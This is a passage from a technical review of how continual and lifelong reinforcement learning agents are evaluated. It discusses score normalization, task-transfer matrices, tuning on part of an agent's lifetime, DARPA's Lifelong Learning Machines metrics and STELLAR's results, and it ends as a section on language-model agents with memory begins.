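If one game has scores in the thousands and a household task has a maximum reward of 1, the average return over both depends almost entirely on the game. CORA's measures avoid this by dividing each task's returns by the highest return on that task. This makes returns comparable across tasks but creates two problems.

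First, the zero point of a reward is often arbitrary. Suppose all episodes of a task have the same length, and an agent's return falls from −100, its highest, to −200, so its forgetting is 10. Adding a constant reward at every step, worth 1,000 per episode, doesn't change the best policy, but the same behaviour now gives returns of 900 and 800, and forgetting drops to 1.1.

Second, the highest return comes from the agent's own run, so the denominator is very small when an agent learns almost nothing. This probably affected the household tasks, where agents' returns were low. CLEAR's transfer scores on the four sequences ranged from −1.8 to −8.0, while every method's score on Atari was between −0.1 and 0.8. Powers and colleagues warn that both measures are less meaningful when returns are low.

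Some tasks have no highest possible return. An agent that earns one point for every step it keeps a pole upright can keep earning points until the tester stops it. The tester can instead measure the fraction of time the pole stays up, which is always between 0 and 1. Robotics researchers often use the fraction of attempts that succeed. Both measures leave out information. For example, a robot that takes 50 seconds to put a cup on a shelf can have the same success rate as one that takes five.

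An evaluator can also divide an agent's score by that of a single-task expert, as the DARPA programme did. Powers and colleagues thought this might be the most accurate way to measure transfer, but rejected it because training a separate agent for each task would roughly double the computation.

### Which tasks help with which

An evaluator can guess that images of apples and pears are similar, but for tasks that involve acting, similar descriptions are a poor guide to transfer, meaning whether learning one task helps with another. *Continual World* (2021), which uses simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a window, pulling out a peg and pushing an object, notes that tasks with similar meanings do not typically transfer to each other. It therefore measures transfer between pairs of tasks and uses the results to choose and order ten of the 50 tasks in an existing collection, Meta-World,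 so that transfer varies widely along the sequence.

To measure transfer from task j to task i, they compared an agent that had already trained on j with one that started from scratch:

transfer from j to i = [A(i after j) − A(i from scratch)] / [1 − A(i from scratch)]

Here A is the average success rate over all of training on task i, so faster learning counts as transfer even if both agents end up equally good. If the average is 0.6 from scratch and 0.7 after task j, transfer is 0.25. The scale is lopsided for easy tasks, because transfer can't exceed +1 but a small drop in the average can make it very negative. If the average from scratch is 0.9, a fall to 0.8 already gives −1, and reaching +1 takes a perfect 1.0.

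The measurements also give a reference value for each task in the sequence, which is the highest transfer from any earlier task. If task 1 gives task 3 a transfer of 0.2 and task 2 gives it −0.3, a good lifelong learner should achieve at least 0.2 on task 3, because it has learned both earlier tasks. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists performance, forgetting and forward transfer as the three measures used with the benchmark.

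Ten tasks have 100 ordered pairs, counting each task followed by itself, and all 50 would have 2,500. The results also depend on the agent. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a similar matrix for a sequence of Meta-World tasks, in which most values are negative. Three tasks gained from practically none of the others. Even training on the same task twice, which ought to help, gave no especially positive values. The matrix therefore measures how well this agent reuses what it has learned as much as how the tasks are related. The agent's output layers restarted from new random weights at every task change, which the paper suggests may have caused some of the poor transfer.

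A benchmark's tasks can also change between versions. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) explains that Continual World originally used the first version of Meta-World, whose reward functions had faults that the second version corrected. The paper used the second version, so its scores and the original ones come from different tasks with the same names.

Another approach is to generate tasks from explicit parameters. Robert Kirk and colleagues, whose 2021 work Baker and colleagues recommend, treat each episode as having a context, which includes the settings and random seed that produced it. In a driving simulator, the settings might be the amount of rain and the number of cars, and the seed might determine the street layout. The evaluator trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another, and the difference in expected reward between the two is the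 generalization gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining parameters that the evaluator controls with content that a program generates.

This lets the evaluator change the rain alone, but equal changes in a parameter may not affect the agent equally. A little less grip may not matter on a dry road but may make it impossible to stop on an icy one. To find out how closely two such tasks are related, the evaluator still has to measure transfer between them.

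Tasks can also conflict. A robot in a hallway may need to turn left to fetch a cup and right to fetch a towel. If nobody tells it which to fetch, it may go the wrong way even though it remembers both routes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes experiments by Kessler and colleagues that separate this conflict from forgetting. They kept a separate output for each goal and let the agent use its rewards to find out which one applied. Farquhar and Gal's blocked answers did much the same for image classifiers.

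### Tuning on a small part of the lifetime

Designers of reinforcement learning agents, like those of classifiers, usually tune over the whole lifetime. For Atari games, they may test each combination of settings on 200 million frames and then report results on another 200 million. Nobody could do this for an agent that will run a water treatment plant for years. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi et al., 2024) proposes that designers tune on only the first k percent of the lifetime.

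For a lifetime of n steps, the procedure is:

1. Run every combination of settings for 0.01 × k × n steps, rounded down.
2. Choose the best combination, for example by performance in the last tenth of that period.
3. Start again with those settings, run the agent for all n steps several times, and report the results.

Mesbahi and colleagues mainly tested DQN, a widely used agent that estimates the value of each possible action. In one environment, Non-stationary Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls on a 10-by-5 board. Every 10,000 steps, two entries in the agent's observation swap places. Random play catches about 20 percent of the balls, and perfect play catches all of them. The lifetime was 10 million steps, with 100,000 for tuning, so the tuning period included about ten of the 1,000 swaps.

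DQN did well at first, but its performance collapsed after 100,000 steps. The same thing happened in a version of Cart-pole with the same lifetime and tuning period. Cart-pole's rules never change, so a changing environment can't explain the collapse there.

Mesbahi and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the settings: by performance over the whole tuning period, by performance in its last tenth, and by the worst of several runs. None prevented the collapse, although choosing by the worst run helped in Catch.

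The settings chosen suggest that a short tuning period favours agents that learn fast. In Catch, tuning on 1 percent of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. In Cart-pole, the short period selected an agent that made 1 percent of its moves at random, instead of 10 percent. Large updates and little exploration produce quick early gains but may be harmful over millions of steps.

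Jelly Bean World is a larger test, an endless grid of coloured items where the agent sees only its surroundings. Some items are always worth 0.1 points, while others alternate between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. Mesbahi and colleagues ran DQN for 1.5 million steps and used 20 percent of them for tuning, so the tuning period included each version of the rewards once. Again, the tuned agent did better at first than DQN with the usual settings, but worse over its lifetime.

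In another experiment, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an agent for continuous movements, controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for 500,000 steps and then run for 500,000. SAC tuned only on walking learned to walk faster than SAC with default settings, but its performance dropped at the switch and it learned almost nothing about running.

This last comparison is less convincing than the others. The default SAC stored up to a million past steps for training, but the search tried at most 10,000 and did not include the default learning rate. Even a longer search could not have selected the default settings, so some of the difference may come from the list of options rather than the short tuning period.

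### Methods that held up

Mesbahi and colleagues then added methods that help a network keep its ability to learn. One penalizes weights for moving away from their initial values, and another penalizes large weights. CReLU passes on each signal together with its negative, so that half of the units in a layer are always active. PT-DQN combines a network that changes slowly with one that adapts quickly, and layer normalization rescales the signals within each layer. The table summarizes how these methods performed with DQN.

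| Method | Catch, 1% tuning | Cart-pole, 1% tuning | Jelly Bean World, 20% tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near initial weights | Good | Slower decline | Best |
| Keeping weights small | Good | Slower decline | Better than plain DQN |
| CReLU | Good | Good only when chosen by worst run | Collapsed after third swap |
| PT-DQN | Good | Steadier under two of three selection rules | Better than plain DQN |
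| Layer normalization | Failed under two of three selection rules | Good under all three | Failed |

CReLU with weight normalization, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, worked best for the four-legged robot. Keeping the weights near their initial values, which worked best in Jelly Bean World, made SAC worse.

These results support the claim that a method can last a whole lifetime after a short tuning period, but they don't show that any method does so reliably. PT-DQN came closest in the DQN experiments, though it was tuned in a separate search with more learning rates to choose from, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

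*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, reports that all the algorithms did equally well when tuned over the whole lifetime. With tuning limited to a fraction of the lifetime, the algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones. Tuning over the whole lifetime can therefore hide the differences that a test of lifelong learning is supposed to find.

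### How to choose k

Mesbahi and colleagues advise choosing k, the percentage of the agent's lifetime used for tuning, so that the agent has time to learn to perform fairly well and encounter some, but not all, of the changes in its environment. They tried eight values from 1 to 100 percent with DQN in Catch and Cart-pole. Lifetime performance improved as k grew, but the amount of tuning needed depended on the agent and the environment.

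Giving the tuning period only as a percentage of the system's lifetime can be misleading. For a heating controller that will run for ten years, 1 percent is about five weeks, too short to include both summer and winter, while 10 percent is a full year. If the controller will run for only two years, 10 percent is about ten weeks. A designer usually knows how long tuning can last but not how long the system will stay in use. It would be more informative to report the length of the tuning period and the number of changes it included, and then test the chosen settings over several lifetimes of different lengths.

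The result can also depend heavily on k. In Jelly Bean World, layer normalization did fairly well when k was 1 percent and worst when it was 20 percent, while CReLU started badly and improved as k increased. Someone who picked k after seeing these results could make either method look good. An evaluator should therefore fix k in advance or report results for several values.

The rule limits the length of each tuning run but not the number of runs. The options listed for DQN in Catch allow 960 combinations. Running each one ten times for 100,000 steps takes 960 million steps, as many as 96 full lifetimes. This is easy in a simulator, but the operator of a real plant cannot repeat its first month 9,600 times. A stricter rule would limit the total number of steps used for tuning.

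Behdin and colleagues go further and propose treating tuning as part of the agent's lifetime, by testing methods that adjust their own settings as they learn. The evaluator would then not need a separate period to tune those settings, though such methods usually have settings of their own.

### What a finite test can show about endless learning

In the traditional view of reinforcement learning, an agent looks for the best policy and stops learning when it finds it. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that much work on continual learning still rests on foundations built for that view. Behdin and colleagues use David Abel and colleagues' definition, which says a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. For example, a system that recommends films to changing audiences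 needs to keep learning, while a checkers program that plays perfectly doesn't.

Every test ends, however, so it can only sample the beginning of such a life. That sample can be misleading. In the DQN experiments, the settings that later collapsed would have looked better in a test that stopped after 100,000 steps. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* calls the evidence asymmetric because a failure can reveal a real weakness, while a success supports only a narrow claim about what the test measured.

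More runs reduce uncertainty only about the part of the lifetime that the test covers. If an agent completes five independent lifetimes of 10 million steps without collapsing, its true rate of collapse within that time could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 20 such lifetimes, the upper limit falls to 14 percent. Neither limit applies to the next 10 million steps. The agent must also start afresh each time for the runs to be independent. If it keeps what it has learned, the runs form one longer lifetime.

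An evaluator can look for signs of decline by giving the agent the same kind of new task at different points in its training. In experiments with the CLEAR replay method, Rolnick and colleagues introduced a new task at progressively later points, and the agent learned it at a similar rate each time. Progressively slower learning would have been a warning, even if the agent still succeeded by the end. A steady rate is encouraging, but it can't rule out a decline after the last test.

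Continued learning is also hard to recognize from an agent's behavior. Early on, an agent may learn a general way of adapting and then use it without changing its weights again. A large pretrained model may do well throughout a test because it could already do everything the test requires. Comparing the agent with a copy that stops learning partway through helps tell these cases apart, as long as the copy's memory also stops changing. Behdin and colleagues make a similar comparison using a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The fixed policy eventually fails, while the agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

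The kinds of change a test includes matter as much as its length. Behdin and colleagues distinguish changes the agent causes, changes in its surroundings, changes in its goals, and situations it has never met. Non-stationary Catch changes the observations and Jelly Bean World changes the rewards, both on schedules that don't depend on what the agent does. Success in either would be weak evidence of how well a system like Lyft's performs, because that system's own actions keep changing the conditions it faces.

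Average reward can be a poor measure of how well an agent does over a long life. Behdin and colleagues point out that it works properly only if the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, and irreversible failures can break this condition. Suppose one robot breaks permanently after a day and another after ten years, and both earn nothing from then on. Over an endless future, both have an average reward of zero. Behdin and colleagues instead suggest deviation regret, a measure from Elelimy and colleagues that evaluates an agent on the situations it actually encounters.

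### Where classification is no easier

Task order complicates evaluation in both fields. L2P's accuracy on the same six image classes varied by more than 20 points depending on their order. Reinforcement learning researchers know less about this effect because each run takes longer. Powers and colleagues used one order for each group of games, so repeating their experiments with new seeds would not show how much the order mattered.

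Tuning causes similar problems. Cha and Cho found that the ranking of image classifiers could change when their settings were tuned on other data, even though the classifiers had exact labels and did not need to explore.

Putting scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. An accuracy of 80 percent is a much better result with 100 equally common classes, where guessing gives 1 percent, than with two, where guessing gives 50 percent. Dividing by an offline baseline, as Omega does, helps only if that baseline is good.

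Reinforcement learning does have an advantage over classification when the environment is a simulator, because the evaluator can generate as many new test episodes as the computing budget allows, restart from the same point, and change one condition at a time.

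## One protocol across five domains: the DARPA programme

In 2018 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Lifelong Learning Machines programme. DARPA's *L2M* describes the aim as building systems that improve while performing their tasks and apply old skills to new situations without forgetting. Five teams built systems for different simulated environments. Some systems classified images and others were reinforcement learning agents, so the programme needed an evaluation method that worked for both. Baker and colleagues, who include evaluators at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and members of the five teams, report the method and its results.

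| Team leader | Environment | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Homes (AI Habitat) | Classify or find furniture and plumbing fixtures |
| Teledyne | Drone flights (AirSim) | Recognize emergency vehicles and traffic equipment |
| HRL Laboratories | Road traffic (CARLA) | Drive a car or motorcycle in a given lane |
| Argonne National Laboratory | Open-world exploration (L2Explorer) | Identify targets, navigate, collect objects |
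| SRI International | StarCraft II, a strategy game | Collect resources, defeat large or small enemies |

The evaluators wanted to find each system's strengths and weaknesses and track its progress. They weren't trying to pick the best of the five, since each environment required different skills.

### Learning blocks and evaluation blocks

A lifetime in this protocol alternates between learning blocks and evaluation blocks. In a learning block, the system trains on one version of one task, such as driving a car in the rain. In an evaluation block, the tester freezes the system and tests it on every task, as is done for the accuracy matrix. A lifetime starts and ends with an evaluation block, so every task has a score from before and after each learning block.

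In the Condensed scenario, the system learns each version of a task in one long block. In the Dispersed scenario, it gets the same amount of training in blocks a third as long, and goes through all the versions three times, in a new random order each time. Versions therefore recur, much as classes do in streams with repetition.

Pilly (2022), in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*, describes how HRL applied the two scenarios to its driving agent, STELLAR. The agent had three tasks, each in dry weather and in rain: driving a car in the correct lane at midday, a motorcycle in the correct lane at dusk, and a motorcycle in the opposite lane at night. Nobody told the agent which task it was facing, so on the motorcycle it had to work out which lane to use from how dark the scene was.

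| | Condensed | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning blocks | 6 | 18 |
| Training steps per block | 46,080 | 15,360 |
| Training steps in all | 276,480 | 276,480 |
| Evaluation blocks | 7 | 19 |
| Test episodes in all | 1,050 | 2,850 |

The simulator runs at 20 steps per second, so both lifetimes contain about 3.8 hours of simulated driving.

### Five measures and their thresholds

Suppose an agent learns to drive a car and then a motorcycle, with scores from 0 to 100.

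| Tested | Car | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 10 | 10 |
| After the car block | 60 | 15 |
| After the motorcycle block | 54 | 70 |

The protocol calculates three measures from these scores:

- Performance maintenance is the score on a task at a later test minus the score just after the system last trained on it. For the car, this is 54 − 60 = −6. The threshold is 0, and a negative value means forgetting.
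- Forward transfer is the score on a task not yet learned, after learning another task, divided by the score before. For the motorcycle, this is 15/10 = 1.5. The threshold is 1.
- Backward transfer is the same ratio for a task already learned. For the car, this is 54/60 = 0.9. The threshold is again 1.

The other two measures compare the system with a single-task expert and also have a threshold of 1:

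- Relative performance is the system's total score over all its training on a task, divided by the expert's total over the same amount of training. If the agent averages 40 while learning the motorcycle and the expert averages 32, relative performance is 1.25.
- Sample efficiency is (system's peak / expert's peak) × (expert's training time to its peak / system's training time to its peak). If the agent peaks at 72 after 20,000 steps and the expert at 80 after 30,000, this is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

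The evaluators average each measure over tasks, or pairs of tasks, and then over lifetimes. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022) defines the measures in full, and *L2Explorer* (2022), which introduces Argonne's environment, points to open-source code for calculating them. Later benchmarks, including the one in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025), use similar measures.

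Performance maintenance and backward transfer both show the 6-point drop in the car score, but they differ over a longer lifetime. Suppose the car score falls from 60 to 57, 54 and 51 as the agent learns three more tasks. Backward transfer compares each score with the one before it, so each ratio is about 0.95. Performance maintenance compares each later score with the original 60, so the differences grow from −3 to −6 to −9.

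Forward transfer, as defined here, measures only a head start, so it misses faster learning, a weakness that Inamdar and colleagues pointed out. For example, META-KFO, a classifier that the Pennsylvania team designed for fast adaptation, had a forward transfer of 1.00 and a sample efficiency of 3.40.

A system can score high on sample efficiency because it stops improving early. An agent that reaches half the expert's peak in a tenth of the time and never improves again scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. SRI's first system had a sample efficiency of 12.22 in the Condensed scenario, although its relative performance was 0.91, below the threshold.

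### Small scores and large ratios

A ratio can become very large when the first score is close to zero. Baker and colleagues had assumed that such scores would be rare, which turned out to be wrong. They therefore added an alternative for the two transfer measures, called the contrast:

contrast = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the score after learning the other task and b is the score before. The threshold is 0.

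| Score before | Score after | Ratio | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.05 | undefined | 1 |
| 0 | 0.90 | undefined | 1 |

The first two rows have the same gain of 0.04, but their ratios are 1.08 and 5. The contrast avoids division by zero unless both scores are zero, and it can't exceed 1 if no score is negative. But with the contrast, any rise from zero counts as perfect transfer, whether the system ends at 0.05 or 0.90.

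Baker and colleagues found contrasts harder to interpret, so they reported ratios, after shifting the scores to exclude zero. The size of the shift affects the ratio. On a scale of 0 to 100, a rise from 1 to 5 gives a ratio of 5. Adding 1 to both scores reduces the ratio to 3, and adding 10 reduces it to 1.36. Pilly reports a forward transfer of 123.59 for an early version of STELLAR over 48 lifetimes, and later 14.76 for the same version, scenario and number of lifetimes. The other measures changed much less, so a likely reason is that HRL processed the scores differently.

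Averaging ratios can also overstate transfer. If one score doubles and another halves, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so random variation can push average transfer above the threshold. The corresponding contrasts are 0.33 and −0.33, which cancel out. Pennsylvania's first reinforcement learning system had a performance maintenance of −60.1, which is severe forgetting, but an average backward transfer of 1.2. Anyone who saw only the transfer score might conclude that new tasks had improved the old skills.

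### How many lifetimes are enough

To decide how many lifetimes to run, the evaluators choose the smallest difference they want to detect, measured in standard deviations between lifetimes. If k is that difference, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / k²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 1.28 limits the risk of missing a real difference to 10 percent. With k = 1, the default, n is 10.5, so Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes, though they add that this is probably too few. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 42 lifetimes.

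An error of one standard deviation can also be larger than the average itself, as with STELLAR's sample efficiency in the Condensed scenario, which averaged 10.02 with a standard deviation of 13.88. When a few lifetimes have extreme scores, as they do here, Baker and colleagues suggest counting the lifetimes that exceed the threshold instead. With 11 lifetimes, at least nine must exceed it for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

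Not every experiment followed the recommendation. The published test statistics imply that Pennsylvania's first reinforcement learning results came from only four lifetimes.

### STELLAR in two scenarios

HRL ran STELLAR through 33 Condensed and 30 Dispersed lifetimes. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets, and the p-values Pilly reports for the difference between the scenarios.

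| Measure | Condensed | Dispersed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −0.24 (5.73) | −2.21 (3.16) | 0.13 |
| Forward transfer | 10.02 (4.92) | 10.71 (2.78) | 0.089 |
| Backward transfer | 1.19 (0.26) | 1.10 (0.15) | 0.53 |
| Relative performance | 2.49 (1.31) | 1.85 (0.71) | 0.038 |
| Sample efficiency | 10.02 (13.88) | 6.25 (3.12) | 0.27 |

A relative performance of 2.49 means that STELLAR's total score during training was about two and a half times the experts' total over the same amount of training, not that it drove two and a half times as well as a fully trained expert. The system probably benefited because its tasks were similar, since driving in the rain is easier to learn after driving in dry weather.

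The drop in relative performance from 2.49 to 1.85 is the clearest difference between the scenarios, but it is weak evidence. HRL compared five measures, and a common correction for five comparisons lowers the significance cutoff from 0.05 to 0.01. Baker and colleagues describe the overall difference as not significant.

They also write that every measure was lower in the Dispersed scenario, which contradicts the forward transfer figures in the table. The 10.02 is probably a copying error, since the same number appears in the same column for sample efficiency. Elsewhere in his report, Pilly gives a forward transfer of 12.01, with the same standard deviation, for what appear to be the same 33 lifetimes. If that value is correct, every measure was lower, as they write. An average of 12.01 would also give a test statistic of about 12.9, close to the 12.67 that Baker and colleagues publish, whereas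 10.02 would give 10.5.

HRL suspected that STELLAR was protecting skills too early. Its SCP++ component resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The agent still drives badly after a short Dispersed block, so strong protection may preserve the bad driving. To test this, HRL cut SCP++ to a tenth of its strength and repeated 15 of the Dispersed lifetimes with the same task sequences.

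| Measure | Normal protection | Weaker protection | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −2.73 | 0.26 | 0.055 |
| Forward transfer | 9.96 | 9.52 | 1.00 |
| Backward transfer | 1.15 | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| Relative performance | 1.57 | 2.07 | 0.022 |
| Sample efficiency | 7.07 | 3.23 | 0.0026 |

The rise in relative performance fits HRL's explanation. The team had also predicted that sample efficiency would rise, but it fell by more than half. Both results may have the same cause. An agent that keeps improving until the end of its training peaks later, and a later peak lowers its sample efficiency.

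In another experiment, HRL removed SCP++ entirely in the Condensed scenario. The team expected more forgetting, but backward transfer rose from 1.15 to 1.85 (p = 0.0005) and performance maintenance did not change significantly. A component's purpose therefore does not reliably predict its effect in a system with ten other components.

### The same agent in two environments

Argonne tested one learning algorithm on the same tasks in L2Explorer and in Roundworld, a simpler environment with fewer kinds of objects. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

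| Measure | L2Explorer | Roundworld |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −4 (11) | 15 (10) |
| Forward transfer | 4.6 (1.5) | 4.2 (1.6) |
| Backward transfer | 2.3 (1.6) | 2.7 (2.1) |
| Relative performance | 1.2 (0.6) | 5 (3.4) |
| Sample efficiency | 1.2 (0.6) | 5.8 (1) |

Forward transfer was similar in both environments, but relative performance was four times as high in Roundworld. A score therefore depends on the environment as well as the algorithm, even when the tasks are nominally the same.

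Baker and colleagues report that the standard deviations of performance maintenance and backward transfer were more than ten times those typical of image classification. They attribute this to how much the tasks vary between episodes, which adds to the usual noise of reinforcement learning. The test statistics imply 13 lifetimes in L2Explorer, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for performance maintenance of about −11 to +3, so the agent may have forgotten a good deal or improved slightly. Baker and colleagues describe the agent's relative performance and sample efficiency as consistent with lifelong learning, but neither was significantly above 1 (p = 0.126 for both).

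The Pennsylvania team's META-KFO classifier learned faster than its DF-CNN classifier, with a sample efficiency of 3.40 against 1.61, but its performance maintenance was −20.81 against −0.44. The team continued with DF-CNN because it needed a stable system for household robots. A single combined score would not have shown this difference in stability.

### How many thresholds the systems met

Baker and colleagues tested 18 configurations on five measures, for 90 results. In the text they report that 52 of the 90 met or exceeded the threshold, but a table caption gives 45 out of 85. The 85 would fit an earlier count with 17 configurations. Counting the averages significantly above the threshold at the 5 percent level gives a third total, 49:

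| Measure | Configurations above the threshold, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 3 |
| Forward transfer | 13 |
| Backward transfer | 9 |
| Relative performance | 10 |
| Sample efficiency | 14 |

The published p-values are easy to misread. Eleven of Pennsylvania's results have p-values below 0.05 because the scores were significantly below the threshold. For example, META-KFO's performance maintenance of −20.81 has a p-value under one in a million. A reader who treated every p-value below 0.05 as a success would count 60 successes, including these eleven.

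The 18 configurations aren't 18 independent systems either. They include successive versions of the same system and versions with a component removed or weakened.

The low count for performance maintenance is partly due to the test. A system that remembers everything perfectly but doesn't improve on old tasks afterwards has a performance maintenance of exactly 0, which meets the threshold as defined but can't be significantly above it. A fairer test would allow a small loss, fixed in advance. STELLAR's −0.24 over 33 Condensed lifetimes counts as a failure, but the same data rule out an average loss of more than about 2 points, at 95 percent confidence. HRL rescaled its rewards to run from 0 to 100, and many users would accept a 2-point loss on that scale.

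Baker and colleagues describe their standard as perfect transfer between tasks and perfect memory, and acknowledge that it can penalize a system too heavily. That description fits the standard for memory, but any reliable improvement is enough to meet the one for forward transfer. Pilly reports that in an early test, a plain network with none of STELLAR's lifelong learning components exceeded the thresholds for forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency, with average scores of 1.34, 1.08 and 1.32, but its performance maintenance was −12.28. A system can therefore pass three of the five thresholds without any special method.

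DARPA set separate, mostly higher targets for progress. By the later evaluations, these were 6 for performance maintenance, 3 for forward transfer, 2 for backward transfer, 1.9 for relative performance and 2.4 for sample efficiency. STELLAR exceeded the targets for forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency. The summary of HRL's report presents "about 25% improvement in performance" and a 7.5-fold increase in learning efficiency as gains over single-task experts. But these numbers match STELLAR's margins over DARPA's targets. Its relative performance of 2.37 was 1.25 times the target, and its sample efficiency of 18.17 was 7.6 times the target.

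### Do the measures reveal trade-offs?

Baker and colleagues attribute the contrast between 3 and 13 successes to a trade-off between stability, measured by performance maintenance, and plasticity, measured by forward transfer. A trade-off should make the two measures negatively correlated, but they found a correlation of 0.06 (p = 0.60), which gives this explanation little support. The difference between the thresholds is a simpler explanation. Teledyne's experiment is better evidence for a trade-off because it changed only one component. Removing a memory consolidation technique raised performance maintenance from 0.56 to 1.68 and lowered forward transfer from 11.69 to 10.47.

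They also propose a new trade-off between learning quickly and learning robustly. The correlation between sample efficiency and performance maintenance was −0.25 (p = 0.03), but this was one of ten correlations they tested, so a result this strong could easily arise by chance. Their main example is a change to Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning system that raised performance maintenance from −14.0 to 4.4, while sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83. The fall is uncertain because the 1.88 had a standard deviation of 1.96 over about 12 lifetimes. The trade-off is plausible, and META-KFO fits it, but it needs an experiment designed to test it.

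### The recovery measure

The programme initially had a sixth measure, performance recovery. A lifelong learner may lose some skill on an old task, but it should regain that skill quickly when the task returns, and more quickly with experience. The evaluators measured how much training the system needed to get back to its earlier score after each drop, then fitted a straight line to these recovery times. If a system needs 400, 300 and then 200 steps to recover, the slope is −100 steps per return.

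Baker and colleagues abandoned recovery time as a measure because some systems never got back to their earlier scores. Leaving out those cases would favour the worst systems. For example, a system that recovered in 400 steps, then failed to recover, then recovered in 200 would appear to be steadily improving. Noisy scores also made it hard to tell when a system had recovered, or which earlier score it should have to reach. They considered a statistical test that is less affected by noise, but it took too much computation.

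The scenarios made the problem worse. In HRL's experiments with two alternating tasks, each task had three learning blocks, which allow only two recoveries, and a line through two points cannot average out noise. Pilly reports a score of −0.31 for one version of STELLAR and 5.29 for the next, and either would be hard to interpret.

A simpler measure could keep the original idea. An evaluator could fix a number of training steps in advance and report how often the system regains, say, 90 percent of its earlier score within that many steps when a task returns. Every other return would count as a failure. The result would still depend on the chosen limits, and the measure would need scenarios in which tasks return many times.

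### Advice for later evaluators

Based on the programme, Baker and colleagues advise against measures that assume an ideal learning curve, in which a system learns every task, levels off and recovers after a drop. Their results include all runs, even those in which the system learned nothing, and they recommend a simple check of whether it has learned a task at all. This check would also help with the ratios, since the ratio of two near-zero scores is not very informative.

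They recommend keeping measures that overlap. Performance maintenance and backward transfer correlated at only 0.33, and relative performance and sample efficiency at 0.36, so each measure adds information. But some of the disagreement probably comes from noise and from the way ratios average, rather than from real differences between the abilities being measured.

They found relative performance the most robust measure and recommend comparing systems with single-task experts whenever possible. But relative performance uses only scores from learning blocks, so it does not measure what a system forgets afterwards. SRI's team also used a measure that accounts for forgetting. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) compares the agent's reward on all tasks at the end of its lifetime with the reward each expert reached. An evaluator who can train the experts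 can calculate both measures from the same runs.

The failure of performance recovery is good evidence for their warning against building measures on other noisy measures. Sample efficiency deserves the same caution, because it depends on when a noisy curve peaks, and a single lucky stretch can move that point a long way.

### Shared tests, computing costs and short lifetimes

In the five case studies, each team ran its own system in its own environment. The teams used the measures to guide development, so the results show how useful the measures were to designers but are not an independent test. Differences between the teams' results are also impossible to interpret, because the systems, tasks and experts all differed.

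The programme's last evaluation removed part of this problem. According to Pilly, all the teams used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with mazes, keys and doors. The Johns Hopkins evaluators supplied an interface that gave every team the same sequences of 18 task versions. HRL ran 100 Condensed lifetimes with a reduced version of STELLAR and 100 with a plain network. This time the transfer measures were contrasts, so their threshold was 0.

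| Measure | STELLAR | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −9.39 | −33.51 |
| Forward transfer (contrast) | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Backward transfer (contrast) | −0.013 | −0.060 |
| Relative performance | 2.47 | 2.31 |
| Sample efficiency | 17.46 | 16.04 |

STELLAR still forgot, but much less than the plain network. Relative performance hardly distinguished them (p = 0.36), and the plain network was well above the threshold for that metric even though its performance on old tasks fell by a third of the scale. The comparison with a plain network was more informative here than the thresholds. STELLAR's forward transfer contrast of 0.014 corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.03, compared with 10 or more in CARLA. The environments and the versions of STELLAR differed, but part of the gap may come from replacing ratios with contrasts.

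None of the five measures includes the amount of computation a system uses. Baker and colleagues made a rough estimate of it for early versions of the systems. They compared the time needed to process each unit of training in a lifetime of several tasks with the time needed when there was only one task. The time per unit was 1.27 to 2.53 times as long with several tasks. They left computation out of the scores because the systems ran on different software and simulators, and some simulators take far longer than others to draw a scene. Computation still affected what the teams could test. In the final evaluation, HRL left out the component that adds neurons to STELLAR's network because it took too much computation.

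As a result, the protocol does not fully test the programme's definition of lifelong learning, which requires a system to keep learning for an arbitrarily long lifetime with limited resources. Relative performance and sample efficiency are supposed to assess that condition, but a system could do well on both while its memory use grew with every task. STELLAR's lifetimes in CARLA, at less than four hours of simulated driving, were also too short to test the condition.

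## Tests of language-model agents that learn from experience

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model does a job in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The agents in this section learn by adding to a store outside the model. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of the language models that Li, Armandpour and colleagues retrained on monthly web pages. The simplest agent keeps the whole record of its earlier work in its context, which is the text the model can read at once. Others write notes, retrieve memories from a database, or save written procedures, called skills, for later use.

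New notes don't overwrite the model's weights, so these agents don't forget the way McCloskey and Cohen's network did. They can still lose an ability, because useful notes get harder to find as more accumulate, and outdated notes may mislead the agent.

The bigger difficulty for an evaluator is that a strong language model may solve every problem in a stream without learning from the earlier ones. Scores may also rise only because the later problems are easier.

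### Comparing an agent with a memoryless copy

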